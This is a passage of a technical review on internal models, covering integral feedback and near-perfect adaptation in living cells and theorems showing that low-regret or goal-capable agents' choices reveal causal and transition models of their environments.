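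Sepulchre and colleagues support their case with examples and simulations, and state that no theory of event regulation exists. No theorem yet specifies which features of the environment a controller must reproduce to produce the right events. In their other example, a circuit of four artificial neurons drives two motors that keep a pendulum swinging. The circuit adjusts two of its parameters and shifts its bursts of activity to match the pendulum's timing. Its voltages have no direct relation to the pendulum's angle, so a search of the controller would not find a copy of the pendulum's equations.

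## Near-perfect adaptation in living cells

Many quantities in living cells stay steady despite lasting disturbances. In biology, adaptation means that an output responds to a change in input and then returns to its old level, even though the new input persists. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, describe robust perfect adaptation as an exact return to a fixed set point that does not require special parameter values. *The structure of infinitesimal homeostasis in input–output networks* uses the looser term homeostasis for an output that stays approximately constant.

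### What exact adaptation implies

Francis and Wonham's theorem assumes that the system is already divided into plant and controller, and that regulation survives arbitrary changes to the plant. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag proved a version for biology that drops both assumptions. The second assumption would require a bacterium to adapt perfectly even if arbitrary direct connections linked the chemicals outside the cell to its motors, which is hard to test.

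Another condition must replace robustness, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to everything and contains no model. Sontag requires the output to detect changes in the input, meaning that one of the output's time derivatives must depend directly on the input's present value through a factor that is never zero. The inputs must also come from an exosystem that keeps returning close to its earlier states, which allows constants and waves but excludes signals that grow steadily. Two further conditions on the equations hold automatically for linear systems, but Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones.

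If such a system adapts from every starting state, a change of coordinates splits it into two parts, one of which contains the output. The second part receives only the output as a signal, and while the output stays at its target, this part can generate every input in the class. For constant inputs, the second part is typically an integrator.

The proof first shows that the system has at least one motion during which the output stays exactly at its target. During that motion, all of the output's derivatives are zero, including the one that contains the input. Setting that derivative to zero and solving for the input gives the input as a function of the second part's state.

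This last step has a simple near-optimal version, derived for this report. Suppose the input is constant and the system has settled slightly off target. The derivatives are again zero, so the input is a function of the output and the second part's state. If this function changes by at most C per unit change in output, and the output is within ε of its target, the second part's state alone determines the input to within Cε, which is 0.05 when C = 5 and ε = 0.01. The second part must still contain a nearly correct copy of the input, but it no longer needs memory to do so, because it could keep recomputing the copy by amplifying the small error.

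Other theorems describe the integrator in terms of molecules. Briat and Khammash (2022), in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, review a result by Gupta and Khammash that robust perfect adaptation implies integral action. For networks that adapt to the largest possible set of disturbances, *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) gives the integrator as a weighted sum of concentrations, which changes at a rate proportional to the output's error. The internal model consists of the molecules with nonzero weights.

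Araujo and Liotta (2018) proved in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* that every network with this property is built from two classes of modules. Opposer modules contain feedback loops, and balancer modules contain parallel routes whose effects cancel. Their later paper, *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), extends the analysis to all chemical reaction networks and shows that several independent integrals can combine to make one molecule adapt.

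### Circuits without feedback

Balancer modules look like exceptions to the internal model principle, because they can adapt without any signal from their output back to their input. In an incoherent feedforward loop, the input raises the output directly and lowers it through a slower intermediate. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (Shoval, Alon and Sontag, 2018) analyses several such circuits. In one of them, the intermediate x settles at a level proportional to the input u, and the cell makes the output at a rate proportional to u/x. Doubling u eventually doubles x, so the output returns to its old level.

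Sontag's theorem implies that such a circuit must contain a hidden integrator, and Shoval and colleagues find it. Their simplest example is linear:

dx/dt = −x + u, and dy/dt = −x − y + u.

The output y settles at zero for every constant u. Let z = x − y. Subtracting the equations gives dz/dt = y, so z adds up the output's error exactly, and the output's own equation becomes dy/dt = −z − 2y + u. This is integral feedback, although the original equations contain no feedback from y to x. For the circuit with the ratio u/x, the integrator is a combination of y and the logarithm of x. Because each integrator combines two variables, no single molecule stores the error.

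Although both x and y decay, this integrator has no leak, because the two routes cancel exactly. Inexact cancellation produces an error. For example, if the coefficient of x in the second equation is −0.98 instead of −1, the output settles at 0.02u. The ratio circuit has a similar weakness. Shoval and colleagues note that u/x approximates a more realistic form, u/(K + x), where K is a small constant. Doubling the input changes the output by about 0.5% if x rises from 100K to 200K, but by about 9% if x rises from 5K to 10K.

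### Dilution and the leaky integrator

A feedback controller in a cell usually stores its accumulated error as the concentration of some molecule. As the cell grows and divides, dilution lowers this concentration even if nothing breaks the molecule down. Del Vecchio (2026) concludes in *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* that any integrator in a cell will be leaky.

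Let u be the controller's stored amount, y the output, r its target and γ the dilution rate. Then

du/dt = g(r − y) − γu,

where g is the speed of the controller's reactions. Suppose the output settles at u + d, where d is a constant disturbance. Setting du/dt to zero gives

y = (gr + γd)/(g + γ).

The disturbance shifts the output by d without control and by d/(1 + g/γ) with control, where g/γ is the loop gain from the previous section.

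A bacterium that doubles every 30 minutes has a dilution rate of 0.023 per minute. With g = 2.3 per minute, about 1% of the disturbance remains. In a cell that doubles every 20 minutes, the same controller leaves 1.5%, and in one that divides once a day it leaves about 0.02%.

*Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* presents a model of how cells defend themselves against hydrogen peroxide, which gives the same kind of formula. The cell makes antioxidant in response to peroxide, and the antioxidant is the store. If antioxidant is never diluted, the peroxide level inside the cell settles at exactly zero, whatever the level outside. With dilution, it settles at a fixed fraction of the outside level. If that fraction is 1%, doubling the dilution rate raises it to about 2%. The messenger RNA that carries the instructions for making antioxidant decays in both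 cases, but this alone causes no error.

A cell cannot stop diluting its contents, so engineers make the other reactions faster. In quasi-integral control, g is a fixed rate divided by a small number ε. Del Vecchio shows that if the loop remains stable, the output settles within order ε of its target, so reactions ten times as fast leave about a tenth of the error. The leak from dilution is as fast as before, and without new input the stored amount would still halve each time the cell doubled.

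How large g can be depends on the chemistry. Del Vecchio ranks reversible binding as the fastest available process, followed by enzyme reactions that modify proteins, then reactions between RNA molecules. Sechkar, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design*, note that higher gain lowers the error but can destabilise the loop. If g has a maximum, the controller above cannot reduce the remaining shift below about γd/g at that maximum.

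A store that makes more of itself avoids this limit. If the controller's production is proportional to the amount already present, then

du/dt = gu(r − y) − γu.

The stored amount u now multiplies every term, so the output settles at r − γ/g for any constant disturbance. Dilution changes the set point, but adaptation remains exact. Del Vecchio's conclusion that every integrator leaks therefore applies to stores whose production does not depend on their own amount. Zand, Anastassov and colleagues (2025) find in *Multi-Layer Autocatalytic Feedback Enables Integral Control Amidst Resource Competition and Across Scales* that only these self-producing controllers, among the three simplest families of integral controller, withstand dilution.

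Their drawback is that they need the cell's shared machinery to copy themselves. If other genes occupy part of that machinery, the term gur shrinks, which lowers the set point. Zand and colleagues propose adding a second self-producing loop that competes for the same machinery, which restores exact adaptation in their model.

### The antithetic circuit

Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2018), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed an integral controller with two molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, and four reactions. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ. It makes Z₂ at a rate θx, where x is the amount of the output molecule. One Z₁ and one Z₂ destroy each other when they meet. Z₁ also raises production in the network that makes the output.

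Mutual destruction removes one of each, so it does not change the difference z₁ − z₂, which therefore satisfies

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx.

When the system settles, x = μ/θ, whatever the other reaction rates are. Briat and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the network, the average amount converges to this value even when reactions happen at random and the cell contains only a few copies of each molecule. In some cases, the randomness stabilises a circuit that would otherwise be unstable.

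With dilution at rate γ, the equation gains a term −γ(z₁ − z₂), and x no longer settles at μ/θ. The size of the error follows from a short calculation in a simple case. Suppose Z₁ produces the output directly at rate kz₁, the output is itself diluted at rate γ, and mutual destruction is so fast that almost no free Z₂ remains. Then kz₁ = γx and μ = θx + γz₁, which together give

x = (μ/θ) / (1 + 1/K), where K = kθ/γ².

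In a bacterium that doubles every 30 minutes, a kθ of 0.053 per minute squared gives a gain K of about 99, so the output settles 1% below μ/θ. If the bacterium doubles every 15 minutes, K falls to a quarter of that and the shortfall rises to about 4%. Raising μ and θ tenfold would leave the intended set point unchanged and cut the shortfall about tenfold, provided mutual destruction remained fast enough.

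### Synthetic controllers in cells

Huang, Qian and Del Vecchio (2018) built a circuit of this kind in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*A quasi-integral controller for adaptation of genetic modules to variable ribosome demand*). The disturbance was competition for ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. The researchers switched on a gene for a red fluorescent protein, whose production occupied ribosomes and so reduced the output of a gene for a green one.

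In their controller, Z₁ is the messenger RNA for the green protein. It also encodes a sensor protein, which triggers production of a small RNA that acts as Z₂. The two RNAs bind, and the cell destroys both. When ribosomes become scarce, the cell makes less sensor protein and so less small RNA. More messenger RNA then survives, and production of the green protein recovers.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of its normal output the circuit kept when the competitor was fully active. They varied the gain by changing how readily ribosomes translate the sensor. With the stronger promoter (the DNA sequence that starts the reading of a gene), the circuit kept about 60% of its output at low gain and about 90% at high gain. With the weaker promoter, it kept about 50% and 75%. In a comparison with an uncontrolled circuit of similar normal output, the high-gain circuit kept nearly 95% and the uncontrolled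 one kept 50%.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of the gains. If a competitor halves k, the output falls to (K + 1)/(K + 2) of its former value, so keeping 95% of the output corresponds to a gain of 18, and keeping 60% to a gain of only 0.5. This dependence on gain is evidence of a leak because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the circuit would adapt perfectly at any gain if RNA did not decay. Their controller also cannot correct disturbances to messenger RNA production, because that production sets the target.

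Mammalian cells have enzymes that can do the same job. In a design Del Vecchio describes, one enzyme activates a regulatory protein by attaching a phosphate group, and another removes it. The cell makes the second enzyme together with the output. If both enzymes have far more protein to work on than they can handle, each runs at a constant speed, and the amount of active protein adds up the difference between the two speeds. This adds a second possible source of leak, because an enzyme that is not fully saturated slows down as its supply shrinks. An enzyme runs at 91% of full speed when its supply is ten times the concentration that gives half speed, and at 83% if that supply halves. *Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells* reports this problem in cells that carried the circuit on temporary DNA. As the cells diluted the DNA, the enzymes began to leave saturation and the controller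 performed worse.

Zand and colleagues also cite an experiment in *E. coli* in which a circuit with two layered feedback loops handled the trade-off between robustness and performance better than single-loop versions.

### Bacterial chemotaxis

An integral controller also evolved in *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by random turns called tumbles. A sudden rise in an attractive chemical makes tumbles less frequent, but the tumbling rate then returns nearly to its old level. The bacterium stores the required correction as methyl groups on its receptors. One enzyme adds these groups, and another removes them mainly from active receptors, so methylation accumulates the difference between the receptors' activity and its normal level. Sontag shows that the total amount of receptor in a published model of this process is an exact integrator.

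Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, varied the concentrations of the proteins in this pathway. The steady tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. Integral feedback would produce this result, because the concentrations affect the set point and the speed of adaptation but not whether the activity returns to the set point.

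Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation became less precise as the concentration of attractant rose. They attribute this to the receptors running out of free methylation sites. Methylation acts as the integrator, so once the sites are full it cannot store any more correction. In their simulations, limited imprecision hardly affected how fast bacteria moved up a gradient, although it made them gather less exactly at the peak. Selection for reaching food quickly would therefore do little to remove the last few per cent of imprecision.

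Accuracy also costs energy. Lan, Sartori and colleagues (2012), in *The energy–speed–accuracy trade-off in sensory adaptation*, analysed a random model of a minimal feedback network. Approximately, they found that

W = cσ²ω ln(ε₀/ε),

where W is the rate at which the system dissipates energy, ω is the speed of adaptation, ε is the remaining error, σ² measures the random variation in the output, and c and ε₀ are constants. At a fixed speed, lowering the error from 10% to 1% costs as much extra power as lowering it from 1% to 0.1%. Zero error would need unlimited power, yet each further improvement by a factor of ten has a fixed price. When Lan and colleagues let bacteria run down their energy in a poor medium, adaptation slowed but remained as accurate as before. The formula comes from a model of one kind of network, so it is not a lower limit for every system that adapts.

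### A computer search with a tolerance

*Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) studied networks of three enzymes and did not require perfect adaptation. One enzyme receives the input, one gives the output and one is an intermediary. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on itself and each of the others, which gives nine possible links and 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. As *A Characterization of Scale Invariant Responses in Enzymatic Networks* explains, 3,645 of these have no route from input to output, which leaves 16,038.

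The search simulated each network with 10,000 sets of parameters. A network counted as adapting if its precision was above 10 and its sensitivity above 1. Precision is the relative change in the input divided by the lasting relative change in the output, and sensitivity is the peak relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. For a 20% rise in input, the output therefore had to change by more than 20% at its peak and then settle within 2% of its original level.

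Only 395 networks, about 2.5%, adapted robustly. According to *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, all had either negative feedback through a buffer enzyme or an incoherent feedforward structure. The exact theorems identify the same two mechanisms, which suggests that a tolerant necessity theorem might hold.

For small changes of input, such a theorem can be derived from the calculation that explains the exact case. Call the input enzyme A, the intermediary B and the output C, and let j_XY measure how strongly the level of Y affects the rate of change of X. The lasting change in C is then proportional to

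(j_BA·j_CB − j_BB·j_CA)/D,

where D is the determinant of the matrix of all nine effects. Perfect adaptation requires the numerator to be zero. In the feedback family, B has no effect on its own rate of change, so j_BB is zero and B is an integrator, while A has no route to C through B. In the feedforward family, the two products cancel.

If a small lasting change is allowed, the numerator can be small or D can be large. Strong feedback makes D large, and then B may leak quickly. If limits on the reaction rates keep D below some maximum, a small lasting change requires a proportionally small numerator. Even then, a network could combine a moderate leak with a partial cancellation, so near-perfect networks need not fit clearly into either of the two families.

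A cruder conclusion holds without any limit on reaction rates. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* contains a theorem that if a steadily rising input makes an output rise and then fall, the network must contain a negative feedback loop or an incoherent feedforward loop. Without such loops, one can reverse the signs of some quantities so that every influence between them is positive. A rise in input from a resting state then cannot lower any of them. A moment later, the state and the input are both at least as high as before, so the system must stay at or above its earlier path, and the output cannot reverse direction.

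This theorem holds for any error, provided that the output's peak exceeds its final level. An output that rises by 20% and then settles at 15% above its starting level meets the condition. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, recommends using results of this kind to rule out classes of models from measured responses alone.

The theorem guarantees that any network meeting the two criteria used by Ma and colleagues contains one kind of loop or the other, so finding a loop in all 395 successful networks adds no evidence that a loop is necessary. Most networks with a loop failed the criteria. The three links that form a feedforward loop have four incoherent combinations of signs, and the other six links can take 3⁶ = 729 forms, so at least 2,916 of the networks contain an incoherent feedforward loop. At most 395 of them passed.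 The search's main contribution is the finer structure it found in the successful networks, such as an intermediary that nearly integrates the error or responds in proportion to the input. The evidence for that structure comes from sampled parameters in three-enzyme networks, and the sampling could miss a network that works only in a small region of parameter values.

The finer structure also depends on the chemistry. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* (2017) describes a similar search over 16,038 networks of genes that regulate one another's activity. To qualify, a network needed an adaptation error below 0.005 and a response above 0.2 when the input rose tenfold. The successful networks again had negative feedback or incoherent feedforward loops, but in the feedback family the buffer gene also had to activate itself. Each gene's product decays in proportion to its amount, which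 would make an ordinary buffer leak, and self-activation can offset this decay.

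## Causal models recovered from agents that adapt to changed environments with low regret

A cell that adapts brings one output back to its old level after one kind of change, while Richens and Everitt studied agents that face a far wider range of changes. If an agent keeps its regret low after every change, its choices reveal a causal model of its environment. The agent must pick each new policy without retraining, using what it already knows and a description of the change.

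### Causal models and interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram without loops in which an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its direct causes, and multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any overall state. When someone forces a variable to a value, that variable's table is removed from the product and the others stay the same. The arrows therefore carry more information than the observed frequencies. For example, if two variables X and Y usually agree, the observations can be identical whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but forcing X changes Y only if X is the cause.

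The theorems use local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to a variable's own value regardless of the other variables. Examples are forcing the variable to 1, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. Such a rule is well defined for any causal graph, whereas making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already influenced X. A mixture of interventions picks one of several at random, with stated probabilities. Mixtures of interventions that force every variable to a set value can produce any probability distribution over the variables.

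The agent makes a single decision, which must not influence any variable that affects its utility. Prediction and classification meet this condition, but steering a robot does not. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, does not change which disease the patient has. Richens and Everitt also require that no single option is best in every state, because an agent with such an option would not need to know anything about its environment.

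### The three theorems

Utility runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the largest regret after any mixture of local interventions.

The first theorem shows that, for almost all tasks, the causal model can be recovered exactly when δ = 0, including variables that the agent never observes. The second shows that the model can be recovered approximately when δ is small and positive, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ.

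The third theorem is the converse, that someone with the exact causal model can compute an optimal policy for any utility function over the same variables, after any intervention. Small errors in the model add only a proportional amount of regret. Together, the theorems imply that the choices of an agent that adapts well on one task contain enough information to solve other tasks in the same environment.

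### Finding the flipping point

Suppose an agent bets on whether X is 0 or 1 and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. X is 1 with probability 0.3, which an evaluator wants to find out from the agent's bets alone. If nobody interferes, the agent bets on 0. The evaluator now announces that X will be forced to 1 with probability r and left alone otherwise. The chance that X is 1 becomes 0.3 + 0.7r, which reaches one half at r = 0.286. At that point the best bet flips from 0 to 1. The evaluator sees where the flip occurs and solves p + (1 − p)r = 0.5 for the unknown probability p, which gives

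p = (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) = 0.3.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may flip too early or too late. If X is 1 with probability P, the regret from the wrong bet is the difference between P and 1 − P. The agent can therefore choose either bet while P is between 0.475 and 0.525, which corresponds to r between 0.25 and 0.321. Putting these values of r into the formula gives a recovered probability between 0.263 and 0.333.

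The general proof repeats this step for each variable, starting with those that affect the utility directly and working backwards through their causes. At each stage the evaluator fixes the variables that are not on the path under study and merges the values of the target variable into two. Because earlier stages have supplied the other probabilities, this leaves only one unknown in the equation for the flipping point. To find the arrows, the evaluator changes the fixed value of one variable and checks whether another variable's probabilities change. For variables that matter only because the agent observes their effects, the evaluator hides all but one of the agent's observations and uses the same method.

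### The size of the error

In each step, let a be the advantage of the agent's original choice before any mixing, and b the advantage of the other choice in the forced state. Since b follows from the utility function, a can be calculated from the flip. Richens and Everitt show that for small δ the error in a is at most about δ(1 + a/b). In the betting example a = 0.4 and b = 1, so a regret of 0.05 gives an error of at most about 0.07 in a. The advantage changes by 2 for each unit of probability, so the error in p is at most about 0.035. If b were only 0.1, the same regret could shift the estimate of a by 0.25.

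The post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* derives a simpler version of the bound, δ divided by the probability of leaving X alone at the observed flip. An evaluator can compute this version without knowing the true values.

Rare events no longer cause the trouble they caused for the heating controller, because the regret bound must hold after every mixture. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.01 and a controller must choose its setting without seeing the weather. A controller that never prepares for frost has a regret of 1 when someone forces frost to occur. With a worst-case regret of 0.01, the recovered frequency of frost lies between 0 and 0.02. The error is therefore about as large as the regret instead of 100 times larger, but the evaluator still cannot tell whether frost ever occurs naturally.

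### Strong and weak arrows

A strong causal link can be recovered even from an agent with a lot of regret. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time, and the agent bets on the value of Y. The evaluator forces X to 1 and, with probability 0.286, also forces Y to 0. If X influences Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.64, and betting on 0 gives a regret of 0.286. If Y influences X instead, that chance is 0.36, and betting on 1 gives a regret of 0.286. An agent that never randomises and has a regret below 0.286 must therefore bet on 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so we can infer the direction of influence from this one bet.

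The same calculation shows a limit on what an agent can learn from observation alone. If its training data only show how often X and Y occur together, and it has no other clue to the direction of causation, it must make the same bet in both cases, so its regret is at least 0.286 in one of them. Richens and Everitt draw a similar conclusion about transfer learning, where an agent trained in one setting must perform in another. Adapting to certain changes requires causal discovery, which is sometimes impossible with the available data.

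In the proof of the second theorem, the evaluator calculates a range for each probability and draws an arrow from X to Y only if the ranges for two values of X do not overlap. This method never produces a false arrow, but it can miss a true one whose effect is about as small as δ.

No method could avoid this entirely. Suppose X raises the chance that Y is 1 from 0.29 to 0.31, and the agent always assumes 0.30. After any mixture of interventions, its estimate of Y's probability is wrong by at most 0.01, so its regret is at most 0.02. It bets as if X had no effect. If a regret of 0.02 is permitted, the agent's behaviour need not depend on either the arrow from X to Y or the frequency of X.

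### Near-exceptions

The theorems hold for "almost all" tasks because in a few finely tuned environments the agent's choices reveal nothing about one of the variables. In one example, X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and the utility depends only on Y's average, so the agent's best choice is the same for every X. Richens and Everitt show that such exceptions require the probabilities and utilities to satisfy an exact polynomial equation. The exceptions therefore have zero volume in the space of possible tasks, and a task drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

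Excluding the exceptions is not enough when some regret is allowed, because environments close to an exception have positive volume. Let s be the difference that X makes to the chance that Y is 1. Suppose an agent betting on Y is exactly optimal for a slightly wrong model, in which the frequency of X is off by e. Its estimate of Y's probability is then wrong by at most s·e after any mixture, so its regret is at most 2s·e. An agent with regret δ can therefore behave as if the frequency of X were wrong by δ/(2s), and no procedure that relies on its choices can do better. The table gives this error.

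| Difference X makes to the chance of Y | Possible error in the frequency of X, regret 0.01 | Possible error, regret 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | no limit | 0.5 |

The last row can apply even when no single causal link is weak. In a chain of ten arrows, where each variable changes the chance of the next by 0.5, the first variable changes the chance of the last by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An agent that bets on the last variable with regret 0.001 can therefore misjudge the frequency of the first by about 0.5.

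These cases are not rare. If an environment's two chances for Y, one for each value of X, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they differ by less than 0.05 about 10% of the time. In those environments, a regret of 0.01 can make the recovered frequency of X wrong by 0.1 or more. The error is linear in δ for each environment, as the second theorem states, but no single slope works for all environments.

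### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables and a decision between two options, with a random joint distribution, a random utility function and a causal arrow between the variables in a random direction. They illustrate the set-up with a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients with two diseases, which nobody can observe but treatments can cure. By curing one disease and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change, an observer can learn how the diseases are related.

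The experiments expressed the regret bound as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention. With a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The average error appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret. In a few cases, sampling error produced impossible probabilities, and the researchers used a random guess instead.

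The simulated agent chose at random whenever both options satisfied the regret bound, which helps the procedure. The evaluator estimates the flipping point by trying many random mixtures and counting how often the agent makes each choice. The zone where either choice is allowed extends equally far on both sides of the true flipping point, so the random choices balance out. With enough samples the estimate settles on the correct value, provided the zone does not run past the end of the range of mixtures. An agent that always flipped too late would cause an error the size of the worst-case bound, and more samples would not remove it. The simulation therefore shows how well the procedure works when mistakes are unbiased and there are only two variables to recover.

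### Testing the assumptions

The regret bound must hold after every mixture of local interventions, which is a strong requirement. Ten binary variables have about a million combinations of local interventions, since each variable can be left alone, swapped, forced to 0 or forced to 1, and these combinations can be mixed in infinitely many ways. The proof uses far fewer mixtures, because it needs at most 5,120 flipping points for ten binary variables, one for each variable and each setting of the other nine. Even so, the agent must do well after changes that may never occur in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that part of the causal model can be recovered from agents that adapt to fewer changes, but they do not prove it.

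*Proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* identifies three further conditions that the second theorem seems to assume without stating them. One is that near-optimal agents do not choose at random. An agent that always chooses the worse bet with probability 0.05 has a regret of at most 0.05, but the published procedure counts a response only if the agent never strays from the expected option, so it would never detect the flip. An evaluator could instead go by the agent's more likely bet, but this doubles the zone in which that bet can be wrong. In the betting example, the recovered probability would then lie between 0.222 and 0.364.

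The other two conditions matter less. Small average regret over observations is enough, although the post suggests that the regret must be small for every observation the agent might make. The proof's inequalities need only the regret after one observation multiplied by how often that observation occurs, and this product cannot exceed the average regret. The remaining condition is that the agent flips once, at a slightly shifted point, instead of switching back and forth. With two options, the counting method makes this condition unnecessary. The agent must choose correctly outside the permitted zone, so the count gives a flipping point within the zone however erratic the agent is there.

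The evaluator must also know the utility function. Suppose an agent earns 1.5 for a correct bet on 1 and 1 for a correct bet on 0. It flips when the chance of 1 reaches 0.4, so a flip at r = 0.286 means that p is 0.16. An evaluator who believed the rewards were equal would conclude that p is 0.3. In this simple case, the evaluator can first work out the ratio of the rewards by forcing X to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise. The chance of 1 is then r, so the ratio follows from the agent's flip at r = 0.4. The evaluator must still know which variables matter and be able to describe changes to them in terms the agent understands.

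*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the recovered model uses the evaluator's chosen variables, whereas a model inside the agent would have its own. On this reading, the procedure recovers the agent's implied beliefs about variables that someone else has chosen. The same evaluator could question one person about diet and life expectancy, then about sodium and blood pressure, and recover a different diagram each time. The post still considers the result valuable and accepts that the theorem improves on earlier arguments for world models by including causal information and tolerating some regret.

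### Agents that are not told, and agents that act on the world

The post's other main objection is that real agents learn about changes through their senses, while the theorem's agent is given a description of each change. One of the paper's two researchers replied beneath the post that adapting without being told is strictly harder. An agent that manages it could also be given the description and ignore it, so the theorem would still apply. The reply is correct, but few agents can adapt without being told. In the betting example, the agent observes nothing, so if it weren't told of the change, it would have to make the same bet whether X was forced to 0 or to 1, and its regret would be 1 in one of the two cases.

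*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives the agent no description of its environment. The agent sees only its own history, so it must hold in its memory any information about which environment it is in. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies a different setting, where the agent pursues many goals. It replaces the worst-case bound with an average one and allows agents that randomize their choices.

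Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the condition that the decision must not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt had expected this to be possible, since the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. The extension has a requirement of its own, which is clearest in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. In one example, an AI agent controls a sprinkler and tries to keep the grass wet without wasting water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The evaluator must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, because the algorithm takes as given the probabilities of every variable that the decision directly affects. The algorithm can then recover how likely rain is in each month. It also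 relies on the agent responding optimally to every change, and the workshop paper's guarantee does not cover an agent that falls slightly short.

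## Transition models recovered from agents that achieve many goals

Richens and Everitt gave an agent one task and changed its environment, whereas Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and gave the agent many goals. In this second setting, a capable agent's choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state, but less about causes. If two features change at the same moment and one causes the other, an agent in a fixed environment needs to know only the probability of each combination. It needs to know which feature is the cause only if someone might intervene on one of them.

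### Environment, goals and agent

The environment is a controlled Markov process, meaning the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities never change. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. The next section covers *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends the result to hidden states and randomness.

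A sub-goal is to reach a certain state, or to take an action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of n sub-goals to achieve in order, where n is the goal depth. An either-or goal is a set of such lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each step is to work, so the robot's choice gives information about those chances.

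The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n. The failure rate is the difference between the best possible chance of success and the agent's chance, divided by the best possible chance.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an evaluator wants to find P, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The evaluator gives the agent a goal with two options, both of which require it to visit s and take action a there m times. The first option requires s′ to result at most k times, and the second requires more than k. The agent must show its choice by its first action, taking a for the first option and some other action b for the second. A capable agent can always return to s for the next attempt, so its chance of success depends only on P.

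The evaluator raises k from zero and records the first value, k*, at which the agent's first action is a. An optimal agent makes this choice as soon as "at most k" is the more likely outcome, so its k* is the median number of successes. The median is within 1 of the average, mP, so the estimate k*/m is within 1/m of P.

For example, let P be 0.3 and m be 10. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 3 and the estimate is exactly 0.3. An agent that switched at 2 would give up 38% of the best chance of success on the goal with k = 2, and one that switched at 4 would give up 46% on the goal with k = 3. Any agent with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, an agent may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate can range from 0.2 to 0.4.

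A wrong belief lowers the agent's chance of success more when there are more attempts. Suppose P is 0.5, the agent acts as if it were 0.6, and the evaluator sets k at 55% of the attempts. The agent picks "more than k". With 20 attempts, its chance of success is 66% lower than the best achievable. With 100 attempts it is 84% lower, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.9% lower. Even an agent that is allowed a high failure rate cannot hold this belief if its goals are deep enough.

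Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for the action and one for its result, and the opening action takes one more, so m attempts need a goal depth of 2m + 1. To recover the whole model, the evaluator repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. With ten attempts per goal, a binary search finds k* in at most four questions per combination, or 8,000 in all.

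### The two forms of the error bound

Theorem 1 gives a bound for every n above 1 and every δ below 1. The estimate differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives its value for a common transition and a rare one.

| Goal depth n | P = 0.5, δ = 0 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.001, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.143 | 0.319 | 0.0064 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.0020 |
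| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.0006 |

Halving the error takes four times the depth. Even an optimal agent must be competent at goals with about 5,000 sub-goals to guarantee an error of 0.01 when P is 0.5.

The theorem's other form gives an error of order δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large. For an optimal agent, this shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the general bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The general bound is looser because its proof uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every probability distribution and so allows the median to lie a whole standard deviation from the average. Over m attempts, the standard deviation of the number of successes grows in proportion to √m, so that of the fraction of successes shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other proof uses the fact that the number of successes nearly follows a bell curve, whose median and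 average coincide.

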